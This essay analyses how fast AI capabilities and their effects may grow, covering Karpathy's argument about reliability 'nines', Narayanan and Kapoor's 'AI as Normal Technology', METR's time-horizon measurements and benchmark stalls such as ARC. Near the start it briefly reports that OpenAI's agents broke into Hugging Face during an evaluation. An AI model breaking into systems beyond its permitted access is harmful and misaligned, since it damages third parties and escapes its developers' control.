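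Agents that work for a long time without supervision also need more nines. If a project has 100 steps and each depends on the one before, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the project correctly only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes correctly 90% of the time. Good tests along the way would help a lot, because the agent could repeat a failed step.

Tests don't help once an agent has done something its developers can't undo. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. According to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years*, Karpathy wrote in October that people were still doing the "archeology" of that incident. He also said people struggle to review what thousands of agents produce together.

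I think this version of Karpathy's argument matters most for an intelligence explosion. Most AI research consists of experiments that take little compute, and an agent that is usually wrong can still run them. Large runs and unsupervised agents need far more care, which people supply for now. Human checking is therefore the slow part that, by Amdahl's law, limits the overall speedup.

### An explosion that has lasted for decades

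Patel asked Karpathy whether a million copies of him working in parallel would speed up AI progress enormously. Karpathy said they would, but that this would be business as usual, because "we're in an intelligence explosion already and have been for decades". Compilers, code editors and search engines all helped programmers build the next generation of tools, and he regards AI coding agents as the next step. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in economic output figures and found none, since growth stayed at about 2% a year. He expects growth to stay at that rate with AI.

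Karpathy predicts that AI will help keep growth going, but that growth won't accelerate. An economy that grows at 2% a year doubles every 35 years, and each doubling takes as long as the last, so this steady growth isn't an explosion in the usual sense of the term.

Patel replied that AGI would differ from earlier tools because it would be labour itself, as if billions of extra people had joined the economy. He added that growth had risen before, from about 0.2% to about 2% in the Industrial Revolution, without any single magical invention. Karpathy answered that computers had also replaced labour, and that Patel was assuming a sudden jump with no precedent. Karpathy doubted the quality of some pre-industrial data but said he was willing to be convinced.

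In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that AI already speeds up AI research substantially and will speed it up more as it improves. He finds it "rather crazy" to expect the decade after 2025 to resemble the one before it.

I think Patel's historical example is a good answer to the claim that growth rates don't change. But even if Karpathy is right that the economy as a whole will keep growing steadily, that wouldn't rule out an intelligence explosion inside AI companies.

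### What Karpathy has changed his mind about

In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy said that useful agents would take about a decade, an estimate he called an intuition from 15 years in the field. As a more specific reason for his long timelines, he said that models were not very good at code nobody had written before, and that AI research consists largely of such code. Coding agents had been little help when he wrote nanochat, a recent project of about 8,000 lines of code for building a small chatbot from scratch. They kept trying to insert a standard component for coordinating eight chips, although he had deliberately written his own.

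This reason weakened quickly. On 26 December he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", in a post quoted in Alberto's *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (2026). By March he had largely stopped writing code by hand, according to *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The training code in autoresearch is a simplified version of nanochat, so within five months agents were finding improvements to much the same code they had kept misunderstanding.

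But John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that experiments of this kind by Karpathy and others have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps.

Karpathy has also changed what he works on since 2025, when he told Patel that he wouldn't uniquely improve an AI company and could do more good in education. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he is helping to launch a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its core knowledge. He evidently thinks this research is now worth trying to automate, though he also now works for a company that would benefit if people believed it could be automated.

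That is a reason for some caution about his October 2026 post. He estimated that about 5,000 people have access to the most advanced systems inside AI companies, which he said can do in weeks what used to take leading experts years. He wrote that most professionals see only a modest benefit, while a few experience "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". Outsiders can't check what unreleased systems do. His remark about the curve is also less of a reversal than it sounds, because he had already told Patel that the exponential would become "extremely vertical", and any exponential eventually looks that way even if its growth rate stays the same.

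The post contains a different account of which work AI masters first. As 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂* summarises it, AI is strongest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and reward the model during training, and where there is a lot of money to make. Writing and everyday advice have improved less. On this account, AI becomes reliable quickly where its answers are easy to check, so the pace of progress in driving isn't a good guide to the pace in programming.

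As far as I can tell, Karpathy has not withdrawn the argument about nines or replaced his ten-year estimate. In November he asked Claude to fill a map in the style of the game Civilization with real data about the United States. Mint's *Who is Andrej Karpathy?* reports that the model worked for about seven hours, wrote around 45,000 lines of code and produced a working map, but left out a few states and territories.

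## Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI must learn from deployment

While Karpathy focuses on how many errors a system can be allowed to make, Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor focus more on how it learns to avoid them. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that much of this learning can happen only while people use the system for real work. If they are right, AI can't improve much faster than people adopt it. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did.

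### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to its effects on society into four stages. The examples and measures in this table come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example from software | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and more capable models | Large language models | Benchmarks |
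| Innovation | Companies turn the models into products | AI code editors | Studies comparing people with and without the product |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change to suit the technology | Software tailored to each user or team | Economic indicators |

The last stage, which Narayanan now calls adaptation, is the slowest. When electricity reached factories, owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator, which didn't help much. Rearranging the whole factory around the assembly line worked, but it took 40 years. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan said that AI had not really started this stage, even in software engineering.

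So far this is a familiar account of how technologies spread, but Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the early stages have to wait for the later ones. One of the World Bank slides is headed "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation". Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Much useful knowledge isn't online, because companies keep it secret or nobody has written it down. Other knowledge won't exist until somebody runs a drug trial or tries out an economic policy.

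Problems can also go unnoticed until people use a product. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Narayanan's team has tried to measure this gap between capability and reliability. It scored models from three leading AI companies, released over about two years, on 10 to 12 measures of reliability, including whether an agent succeeds every time on the same task, copes with small changes, and can tell when it has failed. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. The significance of that gain depends on the starting point, since five points would halve the shortfall of a model that scored 90% but remove only a tenth of it for one that scored 50%. The result is good evidence that capability and reliability are different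 things, but it doesn't show that deployment is the only way to close the gap.

### How the loop worked in driving

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human in history after three hours of training. In *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, the AI blogger Steve Newman contrasts it with Waymo's self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same kind of feedback loop in both. Better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. But with cars the process took more than two decades, because safety limited how much bigger each round of driving could be than the last.

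Rare mistakes show up much sooner in a larger fleet. Suppose a car makes a certain mistake once in a million miles. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would make it about once every 1,000 days, whereas 3,600 cars, roughly Waymo's fleet in September, would make it about every three days. But a company can't responsibly start with 3,600 cars that might still make dangerous mistakes. If it starts with 10 and doubles the fleet after each year of safe driving, it needs eight or nine years to reach 3,600.

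Some mistakes also depend on circumstances that nobody thought to test. Newman gives the example of idle Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot and kept honking at one another in the middle of the night.

Simulation could remove much of the delay, and a driving system can make mistakes there without harming anyone. In 2019, MIT Technology Review explained that trial and error suits a laboratory or a board game but not a car, because a mistake on the road could be fatal. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* describes a driving system that learned entirely in simulation, without data from human drivers. It covered 1.6 billion kilometres, about 30 times as far as Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter of 2026. The simulator runs 42 years of driving in an hour on one machine with eight graphics chips. The system achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks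 and beat earlier systems on recorded real-world scenarios.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that the most convincing evidence against his view would be a real-world capability, such as self-driving, developed mostly in a lab. The simulated driver is only partial evidence of this kind, because a benchmark can't show how it would handle a flooded street or a city-wide power cut.

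Waymo uses both real and simulated driving. On its blog, Waymo (2026) describes an automated critic that looks for bad driving in the millions of miles its cars travel each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. The company says it needs simulation because its cars can't meet every rare event on the road. The flood recall in May shows that simulation hasn't replaced experience on real roads. Still, Waymo's use of simulation suggests that a company starting today would need less road testing than Waymo did, and that the two decades spent on self-driving cars are a poor estimate of how long this kind of learning has to take.

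### Slow effects and slow capabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor defend two theses that are easy to confuse. The slow-effects thesis is that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve. The slow-capabilities thesis is that the models will improve slowly because they have to learn from deployment.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more committed to slow effects than to slow progress in capabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they say their framework predicts that effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and does not predict that capabilities will "hit a wall". But their argument about feedback from deployment also applies to capabilities. Narayanan told Cotra that he expects "much of the learning" to require deployment, and he agreed with her summary that the outside world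 limits the speed of AI development.

Driving directly supports the thesis that AI's effects will be slow. Waymo took years to spread from Phoenix to ten cities, even though its cars could already do most of the driving. The capability itself also developed slowly, partly because cars had to learn on the road. Extending this to AI research requires assuming that AI can learn to do research only through use that is similarly slow and dangerous.

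Narayanan gave Cotra a reason to doubt this when he said that the harm errors do largely explains where AI agents work well and where they don't. Tools that write research reports were more useful to him than agents that shop online, because a bad paragraph does less harm than a bad purchase. Errors in most AI experiments are more like a bad paragraph than a bad purchase, and they do far less harm than errors in driving.

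*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts most of what they say about slow adoption but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Its author argues that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". She also objects to comparing AI with electricity, because earlier technologies helped people think and act, whereas AI can do the thinking itself. She adds that if past false alarms about revolutions proved that AI is continuous with what came before, they would also prove that no change could ever be bigger than past ones.

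Her point about institutions is right, and it is a good reason not to infer slow progress in capabilities from slow adoption. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that AI's effects will be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that a long chain of causes connects a capability to its effects on society, and she mostly accepts that this chain exists. Her objection about thinking matters more, since an AI that can reorganise its own work might shorten the chain. Newman raises the same possibility and adds that nimble firms that adopt AI early could outcompete cautious ones.

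Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge an exception to their thesis that AI's effects will be slow. In a May 2026 post about government intervention, they write that someone who uses AI to attack others "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption" (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). Slow diffusion therefore delays the economic benefits of AI more than it delays the harm a single user can do.

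### What they say about recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, is the process that would drive an intelligence explosion. In a 2025 interview with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan said that he and Kapoor didn't expect it to be "an exception to these patterns". Their reason, given in their September 2025 guide, is that improving an AI's design can't remove obstacles outside the AI. They also thought the field was nowhere close to achieving recursive self-improvement. In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

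Narayanan concedes more in his July 2026 keynote, where he calls recursive self-improvement "achievable in the lab". He says the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. But he maintains that no milestone inside a company will suddenly put everyone out of work, citing, among other examples, clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

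He also thinks people use the term for very different achievements. At one extreme, a model tries changes to its own design or training data and keeps what works, much as in autoresearch. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning an automated search for better settings, which researchers have done for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. He expects the first to come much sooner, because AI is far better at tasks where it can check the result. He accepts that AI could soon greatly improve speed and efficiency, which are easy to check. But creativity is harder to check, and he sees a very long way to go before AI is humanlike.

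Narayanan's concession about efficiency matters a great deal for a software-only explosion, because r measures how fast software efficiency grows as research input grows. If AI can greatly improve efficiency by itself, the loop already has much of what it needs to start. His doubts about creativity are then a reason to think the loop would stall for lack of new ideas. He describes his account of creativity as a set of hypotheses that still need testing, and he bases it on how people and models represent ideas, without using driving as evidence.

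*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay sceptical of sudden takeoffs, likewise distinguishes improvements in models from their wider effects. Its author accepts that AI already helps to filter data, write code and set up experiments, but suspects that more capable AI will remove fewer barriers to deployment than people often assume.

### AI companies as their own users

Even if AI has to learn from use, its users can be employees of the company that builds it. Cotra worries that AI companies will aim their systems mainly at AI and hardware research, learn from internal use and simulated environments, and only then turn to the rest of the economy. By that point the AI might be flexible enough to learn new jobs quickly. She points out that Narayanan is asking when AI will have replaced the last job, which depends on the most cautious adopters. She is asking where the first explosive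 consequences will appear, and a company using its own research tools could be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

Inside such a company, the four stages can take place in one building. Researchers train a model, turn it into an agent, use it the same day and rearrange their work around it. When the agent fails, an expert can see why, and the company can use the correction to train the next version. The company needs no permit to give the agent to another thousand employees. Driving had a similar loop of use and correction, but an AI company can expand the loop much faster because most failures, unlike the Hugging Face break-in, only waste time and computing power.

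AI companies already work this way. Willison notes that OpenAI has published an account of how its research team uses coding agents, and Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

When Cotra put her scenario to him, Narayanan called it "a fair concern" but unlikely, because he believes much of the learning has to happen through deployment. That reply works only if using AI inside the companies doesn't count as deployment. He said his mind could be changed if AI systems there were reaching the level of team leads, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money, which would be "really strong evidence" on how suddenly the effects might reach everyone else. A large increase in code doesn't meet that standard, because people may still be making all the decisions.

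His keynote may offer a better answer. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody can take responsibility for. Only the second is getting faster, and it was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. By Amdahl's law, making that third instantaneous would speed up the whole job by a factor of only 1.5. The maximum speedup should be higher for internal research tools, since they have no outside customers to consult or outside systems to fit into, but researchers still have to decide which experiments are worth running.

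Agents also learn some skills much more slowly than others from internal use. An agent that fixes code can learn from thousands of test results a day, but one that chooses the design of a frontier model has to wait about three months for each training run. A company that does one run at a time gets only four results a year. Small experiments can supply some of the missing feedback, provided their results hold for full-size models. The deployment argument therefore applies inside an AI company, but mainly to judgement about large and expensive projects.

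How much the need to learn from deployment slows progress depends on how many examples AI needs. Cotra suggests that practising ten million times on video games might let a system learn a lawyer's or an engineer's work from 10,000 real examples instead of ten million. She suspects that agents are unreliable mostly because they are bad at noticing their own mistakes and at learning from little data. If so, better AI could become reliable without the long, slow work that Karpathy describes. Narayanan replied that he thinks a long wait is most likely but "not logically required".

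AI companies are also trying to make models learn while people use them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that Google was exploring whether models can keep learning "out in the wild" after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). If that works, AI could learn from use faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, even if they are right that it has to learn this way.

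## METR's measured rates of progress in driving, computer use and software

METR's July 2025 study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compares how fast AI improves at driving and at other work. It converts the results of nine existing benchmarks into time horizons to put driving, computer use, mathematics and software on the same scale. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system took about five times as long to double as AI's time horizon on software tasks.

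### From published scores to time horizons

For each benchmark, METR needed to know how long the tasks take people and how often AI models complete them. It then assumed that a model's odds of success fall by the same factor every time a task gets twice as long. If h is the model's 50% horizon and t is the time the task takes a person, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

The slope β measures how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on METR's own software tasks, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. At that slope, a model with a 100-minute horizon would complete 88% of ten-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

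When developers publish separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR can estimate both h and β. Often developers publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both, so METR sets β to 0.6 and calculates the horizon h that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, the estimates from this shortcut were usually within 25% of those from the full method and always within a factor of two.

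The human times are often rough estimates too. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the study, estimated times for the programming problems in the LiveCodeBench benchmark from how long similar problems had taken him while preparing for job interviews. Such estimates make the length of a horizon uncertain, but they have less effect on its measured growth rate. If every task takes twice as long as Kwa estimated, every model's horizon doubles and the rate of improvement stays the same.

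The method doesn't work for some tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 81.7% on questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which mostly reflects that long videos aren't much harder than short ones. METR left video out of its main results.

### Fast growth almost everywhere except driving

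In early 2025 the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, and METR found that these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use (operating ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard) were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, doubled only about every 20 months (0.6 doublings a year).

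METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Even Tesla's driving software, which improved slowly, got better by about 50% a year. But METR could include only tasks with public scores for many models, and it acknowledges that developers may build benchmarks where progress is already likely. Its data would therefore probably miss a skill at which AI was making no progress.

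One of the nine benchmarks, RLBench, consists of simulated tasks for a robot arm. METR took the human times from the length of the demonstrations that come with 18 of the tasks. It concluded that driving had improved much more slowly than the other domains, which implies that robot control was improving faster, at least in simulation.

A January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026) puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. In five years, a two-minute horizon would grow to 16 minutes at Tesla's rate, or to more than 1,000 hours if it doubled every four months. Progress in robotics may be speeding up. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that general AI models matched or beat specially trained robot controllers on many benchmarks within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

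### How METR measured driving

The driving data come from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two tracking apps. They show the average distance a car travels before the driver takes over from the software, which is called a disengagement. METR gave city and highway miles equal weight and converted miles into hours by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. It counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

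Suppose the chance of a disengagement is the same in every minute, and let k be the mean time between disengagements. The chance of driving for a time t without one is then e^(−t/k). Setting this equal to one half gives the 50% horizon:

t = k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69k

For example, a car that averages 100 miles between disengagements, half in cities and half on highways, drives for an average of two and a half hours between them. Its 50% horizon is 1 hour 44 minutes, which is shorter than the mean because a few very long drives pull the mean up.

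Since the horizon is 0.69k, it doubles whenever k doubles, so the measured rate of progress is only as accurate as the record of k. METR notes that owners may use the software only in conditions they know it can handle, which would make k too long. The record understates progress if owners try harder roads as the software improves, and overstates it if they just learn to trust the software and take over less often. A disengagement also isn't always a software error, because a nervous driver may take over when the software was about to do the right thing.

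METR considers it a bigger problem that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish comparable data. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR finds these claims hard to interpret. California's count of Waymo's remote-assistance stops, one per 206 miles in the third quarter of 2026, would imply a horizon of nearly five hours of city driving. But a Waymo that stops for advice hasn't failed the way a Tesla may have when its driver grabs the wheel. Two quarters of counts are also too few to estimate a doubling time.

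The 20-month figure therefore applies to one company's consumer software, running on a computer that has to fit in a car. It may be a poor guide to the best driverless systems.

### What the difference in rates adds up to

Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months doubles three times and grows eightfold, while one that doubles every four months doubles 15 times and grows about 33,000-fold.

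Each additional nine of reliability requires about 3.3 doublings, which takes five and a half years at Tesla's measured rate and 13 months at a rate of one doubling every four months.

| Doubling time | Where METR measured it | Growth in five years | Time to add a nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Software since 2024, on newer tasks | More than a million-fold | 10 months |
| 4 months | Software in 2024, on the original tasks | About 33,000-fold | 13 months |
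| 7 months | Software from 2019 to 2025 | About 380-fold | 23 months |
| 20 months | Tesla's driving software | 8-fold | 5.5 years |

Karpathy recalls gaining two or three nines of reliability in about five years at Tesla, which is two to three times the rate that the Tesla disengagement data imply. He may be describing different years, since he left in 2022, or he may have counted something other than disengagements.

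The 89-day figure comes from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its software suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Horizons doubled every 131 days counting from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The old tasks had given 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. METR also had times from people completing only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. The rate is so uncertain that the five-year growth figures for software are poor forecasts, though they illustrate how quickly differences compound.

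METR tracks new models on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which has no newer figures for driving. In September 2026, the page still referred readers to the July 2025 study for domains other than software.

### Whether the two horizons measure the same thing

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's measure, expresses doubt that time can measure every kind of difficulty. Driving is a good example. A ten-hour drive is mostly a series of short decisions, and the tenth hour is no harder than the first, so a driving horizon measures how rarely the system makes mistakes.

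Software horizons also depend on how hard the work is. METR says that solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row would count as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times. A long software task has to be a connected piece of work, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. A model's software horizon can grow because it makes fewer mistakes or because it can do harder work.

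Whether a model succeeds seems to depend a lot on how difficult the task is. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to its 50% horizon. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying would help with only about a third of them. METR normally runs each task six times, so if GPT-5 had failed at random half the time, about 97% of the tasks would have had mixed results.

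The estimate of 13 months for a nine in software is probably too simple, because it assumes random failures. On METR's curve, with β at 0.6, a nine takes 3.8 doublings, or about 15 months if horizons double every four months. That is still much less than five and a half years, but it assumes the curve holds at high reliability, where METR has little data. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, which is more than its whole suite contains.

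METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, and METR acknowledges that the 80% horizon is therefore not a fully independent estimate. For driving, by contrast, owners' records cover enough miles to show directly how slowly rare failures disappear.

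### Behind in level or slower in rate

Computer use and driving lagged in different ways in METR's comparison. Computer use had short time horizons that were growing fast. Driving's horizon was growing far more slowly than those of the other domains, but it wasn't unusually short, since METR names computer use as its only domain with short horizons.

A domain with a shorter time horizon than software stays behind by a fixed amount of time if both horizons double at the same rate. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take 23 months at one every four months, consistent with METR's judgment that computer use was about two years behind. If the domain's horizon doubles more slowly, the gap widens. For example, if software's horizon doubles three times a year and driving's 0.6 times, the ratio between them grows about fivefold every year.

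The difference matters for an intelligence explosion because AI research takes many skills, and METR thinks the date of its automation will probably depend on the last ones that AI masters. Suppose AI's time horizon is fifty times shorter for choosing experiments than for writing code. If AI improves equally fast at both, its horizon for choosing experiments will reach today's coding horizon in about two years. If it improves at choosing experiments only as fast as Tesla's software improved at driving, that will take more than nine years.

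### Computer use as a test of catching up

METR had only one short-horizon domain in its data, so it couldn't tell whether such domains catch up or stagnate. One way to find out is to look at OSWorld, a benchmark of simple tasks on an ordinary computer. According to the research institute Epoch AI, people complete about 73% of OSWorld's tasks and take a median of 112 seconds per task. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) gives the best AI score in May 2025 as 42.5%.

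Inaccurate mouse clicks, which looked easy to fix, appeared in more than 75% of the 550 failures that OSWorld's developers examined, often after the agent had made a sound plan. But METR points out that clicking errors may not explain why agents did just as badly on WebArena, another computer-use benchmark, where they can read a web page's underlying structure.

METR lengthens the human times to allow for people's failures, which raises 112 seconds to about 155. If every task took that long, METR's formula would convert the May 2025 score of 42.5% into a horizon of roughly 1.8 minutes. If the horizon then doubled every four months, the score would reach about 93% by December 2026, but only about 57% if it doubled every 20 months. Ho expected more than 85% by the end of 2025, which would have required a horizon of about 19 minutes and doubling more often than every four months.

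High scores on the original OSWorld are hard to interpret. People fail more than a quarter of the tasks, and if some of those tasks are faulty or ambiguous, even an excellent agent will level off below 93%. METR also had too little data to measure the slope, β, for OSWorld, so it assumed 0.6. On LiveCodeBench, where METR could check, the true slope was much steeper and the same shortcut overstated growth. If the true β for OSWorld were 1.2, the rise from 42.5% to 85% would take 1.7 doublings instead of 3.4, and computer use would have been improving only half as fast as METR estimated.

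OSWorld 2.0, a separate benchmark, leaves more room for improvement because its tasks are longer. They take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly fifty times as long as the original OSWorld tasks. Epoch AI counts a task as complete only if the agent passes every check, and each task has about 27. By the same rough method, an agent whose horizon had doubled every four months since May 2025 would complete about 36% of these tasks in December 2026, compared with about 5% for an agent that had improved at Tesla's rate.

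The existence of OSWorld 2.0 is some indirect evidence that computer use has been catching up. METR says that benchmark developers mostly choose tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in one or two years. Tasks of 1.6 hours would be an odd choice if agents still failed half of the two-minute ones. However, developers can misjudge how fast agents will improve.

### Why driving may have been the exception

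Driving was the only domain that METR measured from ordinary use instead of a benchmark. Progress in driving may have been slow because of something particular to cars, or because AI improves more slowly at real work than at tests. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, so AI can readily be trained on them. METR says it doesn't know whether real tasks are just harder by a constant factor or whether AI also improves at them at a different rate.

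Kwa, commenting on Ho's article, predicted that AI would find tasks closer to real economic output harder by a constant factor but would improve at them at similar rates. Another commenter expected slower improvement. If Kwa is right, benchmarks show roughly how fast AI is getting better at research, even though they exaggerate what it can do today. Slower improvement could make progress on real research look more like Tesla's record than METR's software trend, but data from one carmaker isn't enough to tell which prediction is right.

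Some evidence supports one explanation particular to driving, Patel's point that a car has to react at once. *Think Fast* (2026) measures the horizons of language models that have to answer without writing out any reasoning. Those horizons doubled about once a year, with noisy estimates of 246 to 387 days for different kinds of task. That is about three times slower than a doubling every four months and much closer to Tesla's 20 months. The comparison is loose because none of the tasks involved driving a car, but it suggests that progress in driving was slow partly because the software has no time to reason, whereas an AI agent planning an experiment can usually take as long as it needs.

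## ARC puzzles, Go and protein structure: stalls that ended quickly

METR's rates are a good guide to the future only while the trends behind them last, and some of AI's slowest trends have ended in rapid progress. Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to beating the world's best player. Predictions of protein structure barely improved for 14 years. On a set of visual puzzles called ARC, language models' scores rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Yet in all three cases the final stretch lasted only one to four years and brought AI close to human or experimental accuracy, or well past it. If stalls usually end like this, a slow decade in driving or robotics is weak evidence about the decade after it.

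### ARC

The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems it couldn't have prepared for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the first two people to try the 100 secret test puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

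The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, because two harder ones have followed.

| Date | Puzzle set | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest entry | 20% |
| 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest entry | 33% |
| November 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest entry | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 (preview) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% |
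| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best score | 84.6% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best score in OpenAI's own table | 95.0% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |

Until 2024 the best ARC contest entries searched by brute force through combinations of simple grid operations. Language models did much worse, even though they grew enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-4o. Chollet and colleagues blame the way people used them. They argue that a model can apply patterns it has already seen, but can't adapt to a new rule if it no longer changes after training.

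Two methods ended the stall in 2024. One, test-time training, retrains a copy of the model on each puzzle's own examples before it answers. The other has the model search through many candidate solutions. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples and kept those that produced the right grids. He scored 43% on puzzles where the same model, answering directly, scored 5%. Much of what GPT-4o lacked was therefore a way to try many answers and check them.

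OpenAI's o3 did something similar without a separate program to organise the search. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It made six attempts at each puzzle for its 75.7% score and 1,024 for its 87.5% score. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), based on the token counts in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest. ARC Prize speculates that o3 searches among possible chains of reasoning while another model evaluates which are promising.

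The o3 result has some weaknesses. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of ARC's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The cheaper setting cost about $26 a puzzle and the more expensive one about $4,560, compared with roughly $5 for a person. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that this version scored 53.0% on the first puzzle set at its medium setting.

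The stall was also less severe than it looks from the scores. Between them, the teams in the 2020 contest solved 49% of the secret puzzles, so pooling their brute-force programs would have beaten every individual entry until 2024. Few people had a strong reason to try, either. The 2020 contest offered $20,000 in prizes, whereas the 2024 contest offered $600,000 for reaching 85%, in addition to other prizes.

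ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format but uses harder puzzles. The best models scored 3.0% in May 2025, and the paper treats anything under 5% as noise. Nine months later the best score was 84.6%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% in a table it published when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but the best model at launch scored 0.50% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

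The conditions differ in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. The difference between 99.9% and an earlier model's standard score therefore reflects both a better model and better memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness.

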